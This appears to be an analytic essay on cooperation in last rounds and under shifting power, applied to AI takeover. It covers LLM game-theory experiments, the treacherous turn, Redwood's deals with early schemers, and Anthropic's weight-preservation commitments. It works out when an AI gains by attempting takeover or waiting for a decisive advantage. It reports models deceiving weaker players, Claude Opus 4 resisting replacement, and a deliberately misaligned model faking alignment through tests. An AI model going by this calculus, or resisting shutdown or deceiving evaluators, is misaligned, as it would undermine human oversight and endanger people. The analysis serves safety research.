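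Fable was generous to almost everyone in private. It gave up its preferred mixture of tasks, accepted its own shutdown so that the counterparty would receive the credits, and refused to let the counterparty shut down for its own gain. Making the choices public changed little, but Fable was already generous in nearly every choice and had little room to become more so. The video-game player provides a better test, since Fable was more willing to let that counterparty shut down. It was still more willing when the choice was public, which supports Perrault and Wilder's conclusion that reputation does not explain most of Fable's cooperation. One of the public results is based on too few answers to use, because Fable refused 43 of 48 requests when asked whether it would accept its own shutdown for the benefit of its continuation.

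The repeated evaluation could have given models a different reason to cooperate with their copies. Suppose a model can keep 20 credits or give 40 to a copy, and each copy is the giver as often as the receiver. For each turn as giver, a copy then earns 40 credits if all copies give, but only 20 if they all keep. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does should therefore give. Fable's behavior moved in this direction, since it valued credits for its copies more than credits for other models. It also became more willing to let its copies be shut down in exchange for credits, which is consistent with trying to raise the copies' total. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly took more immediate credits for themselves.

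In this setting, the evaluation repeated and the prompt also included a statement that the model's own credits were the reward. There was no mention of a reward in the prompts for the other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 may therefore have become less generous because they were following a new goal. Testing the repetition and the stated reward separately would help show which one caused the drop.

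### When the reasons leave out the incentive

Perrault and Wilder also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the incentive that had changed their behavior. Suppose a model cooperates in 40 percent of private choices and 60 percent of public ones, and half of its public answers mention reputation. If 80 percent of the answers that mention reputation are cooperative and 40 percent of the others are, the whole increase occurs in the answers that mention it. If both groups are cooperative 60 percent of the time, half of the increase occurs in answers that don't mention reputation.

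The researchers could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning. In most comparisons, most of the change in its behavior came from answers whose reasoning mentioned the relevant motive. One exception was task allocation, where GLM treated the video-game player differently but its reasoning didn't clearly attribute this to the games. For the two closed models, the researchers could read only summaries and a short stated reason. These showed almost no sign of several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior. Fable's summaries were more informative but also missed some changes. The hidden reasoning may still have included motives that the summaries left out, so these gaps don't prove that the models reasoned about something else.

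The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a model believes it is being tested. In a sample of 400 answers per model, GPT-5.6 Sol referred to an evaluation or simulation in only 4 answers, even though some of its prompts stated that it was in one. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 percent of private choices and Fable in 4 percent. In repeated-evaluation choices, the figures were 46 percent for GLM 5.3 and 29 percent for Fable. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it believes the situation is real.

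### Regard and strategy in the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 seem to have both kinds of motive. They gave something when the counterparty would not find out, and gave more when others would. In a simple model of such an agent, let w be how much it values a credit for the counterparty relative to one for itself, and let r be the value of a better reputation. It prefers giving 40 credits to keeping k credits when 40w + r > k. With w = 0.5 and r = 10, it gives up as much as 30 credits in public and 20 in private, so it is less generous without the reputational benefit but still not selfish.

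The same regard may not prevent endgame defection. In the last round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 + 3w from cooperating and 5 from defecting, because defecting leaves the partner with nothing. It cooperates only if w is at least two thirds. An agent with w = 0.5 would therefore do favors in private and still defect in round 10, while an agent with w = 1 would cooperate. In Affonso's experiment, the first would count as a strategic exploiter and the second as a terminal cooperator, although both care about the other player.

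Perrault and Wilder did not include a last round, so applying their exchange rates to one is an extrapolation. The private setting hid the decision from the counterparty, but the prompt still mentioned future rounds. The rates also varied with the description of the counterparty, and for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 they fell when the prompt made the model's own credits the reward. These two models' regard for others thus changed less when the decision was private than when the goal changed. Perrault and Wilder expect developers to give future models firmer dispositions, because a model that must work independently with others is less useful if its behavior changes with the framing.

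## When power shifts instead of time running out

The continuation condition implies that even a long future stops restraining an instrumental agent once it no longer needs its partner or the partner can no longer punish it. That calculation assumes that defection always succeeds, but an attempt to overpower a partner can fail.

### Weighing the prize against the odds

Let V be the value an agent expects from continued cooperation, and q the probability that it prevails if it tries to overpower its partner. Success brings a prize, W, and failure an outcome, L. A purely instrumental agent defects when

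qW + (1 − q)L > V.

If W is greater than V, this is the same as q > (V − L)/(W − L). With V = 100 and L = −50, the critical value of q depends on the prize as follows:

| Prize (W) | Critical q |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.43 |
| 150 | 0.75 |
| 100 or less | never defects |

At W = 1,000, an agent with one chance in five of winning expects 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 50 = 160 points from trying, which is more than the 100 it gets by cooperating. At W = 150, the same agent expects −10 points from trying.

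W measures how much the agent values what it would win, so it depends on the agent's ambitions as well as on how much there is to take. Suppose two agents could each seize ten times the computing power they get by cooperating. One values every additional unit of computing power equally, without limit, so W = 1,000. The other has a limited project that cooperation already largely supports, so W = 150. With an even chance of success, the ambitious agent defects and the modest one keeps cooperating, although they are equally strong.

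Modest goals offer less protection once the agent stops needing its partner. If the partner can no longer punish a failed attempt, L rises to 0 and the modest agent's critical q falls from 0.75 to 0.67. If the agent also learns to do most of what the partner did for it, V might fall to 20, which would lower the critical q to 0.13, slightly below the ambitious agent's original threshold.

Lengthening the future doesn't solve this problem. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 points per round, control is worth 100 per round, and a failed attempt loses the agent 50 points once. At δ = 0.9, V is 100 and W is 1,000, as for the ambitious agent. At δ = 0.99, V is 1,000 and W is 10,000, so the critical q falls from 0.14 to about 0.10. The extra rounds raise the values of cooperation and control tenfold, while the penalty for failure stays the same.

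### Why a rising party cannot bind itself

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because tit-for-tat works only if the victim survives the first defection and can retaliate.

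This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain it would later gain by breaking. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. In his model, two states divide a resource worth 1 per round. The rising state proposes a division each round, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Fighting reduces each state's payoff by c, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ in the first round and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later round.

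Take p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.7. From round 2 on, the rising state offers only as much as its rival could expect from fighting at that point, which is 0.3/0.3 − 0.2 = 0.8 in total, or 0.24 per round. Even if the rising state hands over the entire resource in round 1, accepting is worth only 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.56 to the declining state. Fighting at once is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.2 = 2.13, so it fights. In general, it does so when

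δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Both states would prefer a permanent agreement that gave the declining state 0.65 per round. It would be worth 2.17 to the declining state and 1.17 to the rising one, compared with 2.13 and 0.80 from war. But both sides know that after round 1 the rising state could demand 0.76 per round instead of the agreed 0.35. Fearon emphasizes that neither has misjudged the other's motives. Even if its rival would never attack, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

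In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone produced the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. He also notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack.

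An AI that expects to become more capable is in a similar position to Russia. Even if it sincerely intends to keep cooperating, it may be unable to guarantee that it will, and developers who recognize this have a reason to restrict it while they still can. The roles are reversed if an AI expects its developers to tighten their controls or replace it. The AI is then the declining party and has a reason to act early. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states, and warns of a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

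Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power must be to cause fighting. In his model, the declining state makes the offers, and war destroys a fraction d of the resource. If the states are patient enough, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the resource, this threshold is 0.25. A single jump from 0.3 to 0.7 exceeds it, but if the same rise happens in four separate steps of 0.1, no step does.

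Powell finds the same mechanism in first-strike problems like that of the gunslingers. A side that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

### An experiment with shifting power

People usually cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the game is likely to continue. Fearon's model predicts the opposite when power is about to shift. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested this prediction with 72 students, using the values of p₁, p₂ and c given above. Half the students played with δ = 0.7, where the declining player should reject every first-round offer. The other half played with δ = 0.3, where that player should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

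Each student played against 11 others in turn, then repeated the series. If a declining player rejected an offer, both players lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who received the resource until the game ended. In the first series, the two groups rejected first-round offers at almost the same rate, 54 percent at δ = 0.7 and 55 percent at δ = 0.3. In the second series, the rates were 63 and 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, which students rejected 61 percent of the time at δ = 0.7 and 35 percent at δ = 0.3.

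The students moved in the predicted direction but did not match the exact predictions. At δ = 0.7, they accepted more than a third of the offers that they should have rejected. At δ = 0.3, they rejected about half of the offers, partly because the average offer was only 0.63. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 game with students in a game theory course. Some had already heard a lecture on repeated games, which covered how punishment can support cooperation. Their rejection rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of the other students, though the sample was too small to rule out no difference.

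*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) reports similar evidence from a separate laboratory experiment, in which people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. The game models situations where winning a conflict now changes the players' later positions, as it would for an agent that gained lasting control.

### The treacherous turn

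In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI that is still weak cooperates more as it becomes smarter, and its good behavior in tests persuades people to give it more freedom.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why the AI stops cooperating once it is strong enough. A strong agent can take by force what it previously had to trade for. It can also resist attempts to shut it down or alter its goals, so it no longer needs to appear friendly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to King Lear's elder daughters, who make elaborate declarations of love while he decides how to divide his kingdom.

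The scenario depends on four things:

- The AI's goals must conflict with people's goals. If they don't, control is worth no more to it than cooperation, and it has no reason to defect at any q.
- It must plan across time. An AI that grabbed every immediate gain would reveal itself while people could still correct it.
- It must know its own strength well enough to judge q, and to distinguish a real opportunity from a test.
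- It must gain a decisive advantage, so that q is close to 1 and nobody can impose a serious penalty.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists the ability to deceive, and argues that current systems already show the separate abilities that a treacherous turn would combine.

The power condition can hold without a decisive advantage. The ambitious agent in the example gains by defecting once q passes 0.14, even though it would still fail about six times in seven. It may wait, however, because it expects better odds later. If q is 0.2 now and will be 0.9 in the next round, defecting now is worth 160 points. Cooperating for one more round and then defecting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 895, or about 816, where the 0.9 is the discount factor. V must therefore include the value of the option to defect later, which can keep an AI that is gaining power cooperative well beyond the simple threshold.

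If the agent instead expects a new safeguard to lower q to 0.05 permanently, it does better to defect now and get 160 points than to wait and get 100 from continued cooperation. An AI that expects to keep gaining strength is therefore the most likely to wait for a decisive advantage, while one that expects to lose its chance may make an early attempt that people can defeat.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. The LessWrong entry that quotes him responds that many tasks reward general capability, but few reward having exactly the goals of a human. An AI may also need to lie less than Goertzel suggests. While it is weak, cooperating serves its goals best, so it can behave normally without pretense and has to lie only when someone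 asks about its goals or tests what it would do with more power.

### What might hold a stronger agent back

If power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to renegotiate as they go, as Powell's condition suggests, which is a good reason to doubt that every shift in power must end in conflict. But the terms can become steadily worse for the weaker side. To keep the ambitious agent cooperating, people would have to make cooperation worth 475 points when q is 0.5 and 895 when q is 0.9, out of a prize of 1,000. They would also have to make those terms credible, perhaps through contracts or legal rights. If they leave the terms unchanged, a small increase in q, from 0.13 to 0.15, is enough to cross the threshold, and behavior can change abruptly.

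Other powerful parties could make defection less attractive. If rival AIs or states would resist a takeover, q is lower and failure is worse. *MAD Chairs* (2025) argues that domination is unintelligent as well as immoral, because taking turns does better in its repeated game than strategies that keep some players in an inferior position. However, its formal proof compares turn-taking with only one such "caste" strategy, and the result may not apply to an agent that can permanently remove its rivals and never needs a turn from them. Rivals also protect weaker parties only if they have a reason to defend them rather than share in the gains.

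An agent that simply maximizes expected value considers only its average chance of success, so being unsure of its strength does not by itself make it hold back. If q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, the average is 0.2 and the ambitious agent still expects 160 points from defecting. Uncertainty restrains an agent only if the agent dislikes risk or can learn more by waiting. An agent that overestimates its strength may also defect when it should not.

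The weaker side can misjudge the odds too. Fearon reports that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, and it went to war. Japan could not reveal how it planned to win without reducing its chances. An AI would have a similar reason to conceal a capability, so developers might underestimate q until the AI acted.

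Generosity might be another restraint, since a very powerful agent could keep people safe and well off by giving up a tiny share of its resources. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith describes niceness as giving some weight to what others want, including helping them when doing so takes few resources. He also separates the worry that AI will kill people and violate their rights from the worry that its values, rather than human ones, will determine the future.

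The argument that a powerful AI could be generous while giving up little mainly addresses the worry that it would kill people or violate their rights. Suppose the ambitious agent is certain to win 1,000 points and could leave people unharmed by giving up 10 of them. It would do so if its regard for people were worth slightly more than 10 points. To refrain from taking control at all, it would have to give up 900 points, the difference between W and V. A mildly kind AI might therefore take over and then treat people well. Carlsmith attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that only hard power and ethics make boundaries hold. On that view, people who have lost their power depend entirely on the AI's ethics. It remains disputed whether training produces even mild kindness.

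### The evidence from models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested models in a game with no chance to retaliate. In each round, copies of the same model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Attacking alone was the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then doing nothing while another player attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions:

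| Version | Games ending in an attack | Players who attacked | Attacks in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65.0% | 49.4% | 51 of 52 games |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59 of 65 games |
| Two players, exactly ten rounds | 100% | 82.5% | 60 of 80 games |
| Two players with messages, length unknown | 42.5% | 25.6% | 33 of 34 games |

Adding a third player would make an attack more likely even if each player behaved as before, but the share of players who attacked also rose. This counts against the hope that more strong parties will automatically bring restraint, although none of these players could defend another.

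Sonnet never attacked in the two-player games of unknown length, but all 20 of its ten-round games ended in an attack. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated to the end. The models in Chupilkin's ten-round games often reasoned backward from the last round, which Pal and colleagues' models did not appear to do. The results may differ because a player who waits in Chupilkin's games can lose everything to a first strike, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma can still respond in the next round.

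These games show what can happen when nobody can retaliate, but the players remain equally strong throughout, and Chupilkin leaves shifts in power to future work. The models also received only a ranking of the outcomes, without numerical values, so it is impossible to calculate whether attacking was worth more than continued peace.

Payne's simulated nuclear crises included a scenario about a transition of power. Across all the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. This resembles the behavior of an agent that is reliable while little is at stake and exploits its reputation later. However, these figures compare levels of escalation, so they do not show that Claude became less reliable as it grew stronger.

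The forum post *So Long Sucker* comes closer to comparing strong and weak partners. It is named after a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, in which a player must eventually betray its allies to win. The post reports on 162 games run in January 2026 with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Gemini won 9 percent of the short games, which lasted about 17 turns, but 90 percent of the longest ones, which lasted about 54. Gemini repeatedly offered to keep other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then declared the bank closed.

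Four copies of Gemini never mentioned the bank in 16 games against each other. Instead, they referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. The author concludes that Gemini exploits weaker models but cooperates with equals it expects to reciprocate.

The copies were identical to Gemini as well as equally strong, so they may have cooperated because they all favored the same plan. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four identical players would average that however they treated one another. The other models may also have been too confused for a fair comparison, since one commenter on *So Long Sucker* found that Kimi K2 kept inventing facts about who held which chips. Another commenter noted that the best strategy may change when all the players are skilled, so less deception between copies does not necessarily mean Gemini was less willing to deceive.

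Pairing Gemini with a different model of equal skill would help separate the effects of strength from those of similarity. To test the power condition directly, experimenters could tell a model the values of V, W and L and vary q between otherwise identical games, with no prospect of better odds later. With V = 100 and L = −50, a purely instrumental agent should start defecting at a q of about 0.14 when W is 1,000 and about 0.75 when W is 150. An agent that also valued continued cooperation for its own sake, at another 100 points, would start defecting at about 0.24 when W is 1,000 and would never defect when W is 150.

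## What can sustain cooperation past the end

In a known last round of the standard game, an instrumental agent whose partner cooperates gains 2 points by defecting. To keep it cooperating, designers can hide which round is last or penalize defection by more than 2 points afterward. They can also try to train an agent that values returning cooperation at more than 2 points. Some of these remedies fail if the agent becomes too strong for anyone to penalize.

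### Hiding the end

An agent that doesn't know which round is the last has to weigh the 2 points against the rounds that may follow. Normann and Wallace, in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, compared games with a known end, an unknown end, and a high or low continuation probability. An earlier version, *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (2004), reports that how a game ended did not significantly affect cooperation rates.

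But an average over a whole game can hide what happens at its end. If people cooperate 80 percent of the time in rounds 1 to 9 and never in round 10, their average is 72 percent. A comparison of averages could easily miss the 8-point difference between them and a group that cooperates 80 percent of the time throughout.

Hiding the end sustains cooperation only by affecting the agent's own estimate of δ. Suppose an agent with a grim-trigger partner normally expects δ = 0.9, then sees a sign that the game may be about to stop. Let x be the chance it now gives to another round. If that round happens and δ returns to 0.9, the remaining rounds are worth 30 points after cooperation and 10 after defection. Cooperating now is worth 3 + 30x and defecting is worth 5 + 10x, so the agent cooperates as long as x is at least 0.1. If the sign lowers δ permanently, the agent cooperates only if the new δ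 meets the usual threshold of 0.5.

A reliable warning that the last round has come is enough to make this agent defect, though a vague rumor may not be. Suppose a message appears in 95 percent of last rounds and 1 percent of other rounds. An agent that sees it should estimate about a 9 percent chance of another round and defect. A published retirement date could have the same effect on an AI system.

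Players can also work out the end from the course of the game. In *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player receives the true number of rounds and the other receives a number five too low. In a game of 15 rounds, the player who received 10 discovers in round 11 that the game will last until round 15. Because the end is not common knowledge, cooperating until the second-last round and defecting in the last is an equilibrium, as is constant defection.

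Hiding the end doesn't help against a shift in power, which can make defection profitable however many rounds remain.

### Reputation with third parties

Defecting in the last round with one partner can still lower an agent's later payoffs if other people learn about it. Suppose the agent will later meet n other partners, once each, and each has a probability s of hearing about the defection. A partner who hears about it defects, so the agent gets 1 point from that meeting instead of 3. The expected loss is 2sn points, which exceeds the 2-point gain from defecting if sn is greater than 1. If each later partner has a one-in-four chance of hearing, the agent needs at least five of them for cooperation in the last round to pay off.

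Reputation can give people a reason to cooperate with a partner they won't deal with again, because they still have future partners to lose. That reason disappears if they won't have future partners either, as when a seller is about to leave eBay.

Observers can also misinterpret what they hear. If someone refuses to cooperate with a known defector, the refusal is itself recorded as a defection, and the person may then look like a cheat. Observers can avoid this mistake if they also know whom the person was dealing with, but this requires much more information.

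Reputation can sustain cooperation even after power shifts between two parties. An agent that has outgrown one partner may still depend on others who would refuse to deal with it if it betrayed that partner. Reputation stops working once the agent needs none of these others or can overpower them together.

### A bond larger than the gain from defecting

Players can also arrange the penalty in advance. Suppose each deposits 3 points with a neutral third party before the last round, and loses the deposit by defecting. Whatever the partner does, cooperating is now better:

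| Partner's move | Cooperate | Defect without a bond | Defect with a bond of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3 | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| **Defects** | 0 | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The bond must exceed both T − R, the 2 points gained by exploiting a cooperator, and P − S, the 1 point saved by defecting against a defector. With these payoffs, any bond above 2 points is enough. The agent doesn't need to care about its partner or expect another round to cooperate.

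Players need a new bond for each round, because a bond for the last round alone would not sustain cooperation in the earlier ones. With only that bond, self-interested players would cooperate in round 10 whatever had happened before, so neither could credibly threaten to defect there in reply to a defection in round 9. Backward induction would then lead them to defect in rounds 1 to 9.

The third party must also be able to detect defection. If it catches only half of all defections, the bond has to be larger than 4 points. If it sometimes confiscates a cooperator's deposit by mistake, the bond has to be larger still.

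Whether a bond deters an agent that is growing more powerful depends on the bond's size and on whether the agent could take it back after succeeding. The ambitious agent from the previous section values cooperation at 100 points, control at 1,000 and a failed attempt at −50. When its chance of success is 0.9, an attempt is worth 895 points. A bond that it loses whether or not it succeeds would have to exceed 795 points to deter it. If it could take the bond back after succeeding, it would lose the bond only in the one case in ten where it fails. The bond would then have to exceed 7,950 points, several times what the agent hopes to win, and few agents could deposit that much.

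### What language models do under these mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition and reputation with two mechanisms that can sustain cooperation in a single game. Under mediation, a player can let a third party choose its move according to a plan that everyone has seen. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. In the standard game, a player whose partner delegates then earns 3 points by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 3 points, the defector ends up with 2 and would have earned 3 by cooperating.

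The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. The prompts told every model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent the payoff when everyone cooperates:

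| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition, δ = 0.8** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 32% | not calculated |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. This selection eliminated what little cooperation there was when no mechanism was in place. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that played badly, and cooperation became almost complete.

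The results for mediation and contracts are most relevant to the last round, because the models played each of those games only once. Nearly all of them defected when nothing enforced cooperation, and many cooperated when defection no longer benefited them. In their written reasoning, they mainly cited their own gain. Agents that follow a selfish goal can therefore cooperate even when no rounds remain, provided that someone enforces the terms.

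They can also help write those terms. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them, so one good proposal was often enough for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts before selection.

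Reputation was much less effective, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that it can support full cooperation in theory. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Showing them the records of earlier partners slightly reduced cooperation. A lower continuation probability was associated with more cooperation, even though it should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. Developers therefore can't assume that a reputation system will restrain language models because it would restrain a perfectly rational player.

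The software carried out every mediator's plan and every payment, so no model could ignore a contract or overpower the mediator. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about what would happen after a shift of power.

### Contract rights for AI systems

An AI system can't post a bond if it owns nothing, or rely on a contract that no court will enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

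One model starts with a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and the payoffs are the standard ones multiplied by 1,000. Under current law, a company that owns such an AI may shut it down or retrain it at will. An AI that expects this already faces the worst outcome, so the threat of legal punishment does little to deter it.

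Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough to sustain cooperation. Such a right benefits the AI but disadvantages humans, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it later. If the AI expects them to withdraw it, the relationship becomes a repeated game whose final round has no such protection, and backward induction leads both sides back to attacking.

Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 points and the seller gets 0. If the seller can sue, each ends up with 2. The buyer then does better by paying, getting 3 points instead of 2 if the seller delivers, and 2 instead of 1 if the seller doesn't. This works even in the last trade because a court imposes the penalty, so it doesn't depend on losing later trades.

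However, no court can enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on the value of future trade to prevent attacks. With their payoffs, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 points instead of 3,000, so future trade must be worth more than 2,000 points to deter an attack. If trade brings each side 40 points per period, it is worth 4,000 in total at δ = 0.99 but only 800 at δ = 0.95. Contract rights can thus prevent cheating in the last trade, but not an attack by an AI that expects the whole relationship to end soon. Mutual attack also remains a possible equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 points by attacking and 0 by waiting.

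Salib and Goldstein's proposal is also meant mainly for AIs of moderate power. They accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people, but argue that comparative advantage may make this happen later than many expect. Even an AI that is better than people at every task can gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time where it is most productive. This gives the AI a reason to trade, but control may still be worth more to it than trade.

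### Deals with AIs that expect to be replaced

An AI that expects a more capable successor to replace it is already near a last round. In *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, June 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed paying such AIs to cooperate. They define a schemer as an AI that conspires against its developers while appearing cooperative, and they focus on early schemers, which have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

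With a chance that small, the ambitious agent would expect to lose about 40 points by attempting a takeover, so it would have little reason to try. It might still sabotage safety research to help a later AI with similar goals. Under the proposed deal, it would stop the sabotage, reveal its misalignment and report security weaknesses. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

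The developer's promised payment can deter sabotage because the AI forfeits it if people discover the sabotage. Suppose sabotage is worth 10 points to the AI. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people would pay what they owe and an 80 percent chance that they would eventually discover sabotage. Sabotage then lowers its expected payment by 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the promised amount, so the AI keeps the deal if the promised payment is worth more than 25 points. If it thinks the chance of being paid is 10 percent, the payment must be worth more than 125 points.

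Redwood Research regards human credibility as the main obstacle. AIs are not legal persons, so they cannot sue if the developer refuses to pay. They may also know that people have broken promises before and that researchers sometimes train models on false information. A larger offer can compensate for an AI's doubt, but an implausibly large one may increase it. The foundation is meant to help because the AI would have to trust the trustees instead of the company.

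The AI's promise is also hard to enforce. Developers can't easily verify that it has stopped sabotaging them, and a copy working on another task may not know about the deal. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents that describe the agreement, and making the payment depend on a later investigation. A payment delayed in this way can still motivate a patient AI, but not one that cares only about the near future.

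*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later forum post, recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Such deals avoid long-term promises but are less suited to securing good conduct that takes years to confirm. Redwood Research lists experiments with current models among the next steps, so the case for long-term deals rests on argument so far.

These deals are not designed to survive a shift of power. Redwood Research expects that powerful AIs whose ambitions grow with the available resources would ignore such offers and try to take over. People might have to offer such an AI a substantial share of control over the future to satisfy it.

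### Promises to retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised that for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record any preferences about future models, but it does not commit to acting on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

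Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options.

A credible promise of preservation and possible return could make accepting retirement less bad for a model that wants to continue. Suppose successful resistance is worth 150 points and failed resistance −50. If retirement means permanent deletion, worth 0, resisting has the higher expected value when its chance of success exceeds 0.25. If preservation and the possibility of return are worth 40 points, that threshold rises to 0.45. A model that does not care about continuing would have no reason to respond to the promise. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed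 it.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights differs from a bond because it holds however the model behaves. It reduces what a model could gain by resisting retirement, but gives the model no reason not to exploit someone in its final task. The model could even learn from the interview that its last round has arrived.

Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users. It also gave the model a place to publish essays after the model asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is not committing to do the same for every model.

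*Model weight preservation*, a newsletter article, quotes Mowshowitz's point that future models will know how people treated earlier ones and form expectations from it. Keeping a promise to preserve weights could therefore raise a later model's estimate that people will honor a deal. Neither of Anthropic's announcements reports a test of this, but researchers could run one by repeating the fictional replacement scenarios with and without a description of the promise. Even a model that believed the promise would need it less once it could preserve its own weights.

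### Training cooperation as a value

A bond or contract can sustain cooperation only while someone can enforce it, but an agent that values returning cooperation enough needs no enforcement. Tewolde and colleagues mention research on fine-tuning language models toward moral decisions, but note that this depends on developers and users choosing to do it. They also warn that optimizing agents for their own reward in one-off dilemmas tends to produce defection.

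Developers would therefore have to reward the model for returning cooperation, and not for its points, when the end is known. They would also have to vary the circumstances, so that a rule such as "cooperate unless this is the last round" earns less than cooperating throughout. They could keep some kinds of situation out of the training and use them as tests:

| Feature | Varied in training | Kept for testing |
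|---|---|---|
| **The end** | Hidden, random, or announced in many different wordings | Indirect signs, such as a retirement notice |
| **Gain from defecting** | 1 to 4 points | 10 points or more |
| **Who finds out** | The partner, later partners or nobody | An unfamiliar kind of observer |
| **Relative strength** | The partner can retaliate | The partner can't retaliate |

The last row matters because a motive strong enough to keep an agent cooperating in the last round can be far too weak when power shifts and the agent has much more to gain by defecting.

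Varied training still can't guarantee that a model will come to value cooperation. If developers reward cooperation in an announced last round, the reward gives that round a later consequence for the model. A strategic model could cooperate there for the same reason it cooperates in round 1, then defect once it believed training was over. During training, it would act the same way as a model that cooperates out of habit or genuine concern.

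Tests have the same weakness if the model recognizes them. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers produced a misaligned version of Claude to see whether it would hide its goals in safety tests. The model decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed them. The experiment shows that a model can plan around a test, but not how often misalignment arises by itself, because the researchers created it on purpose.

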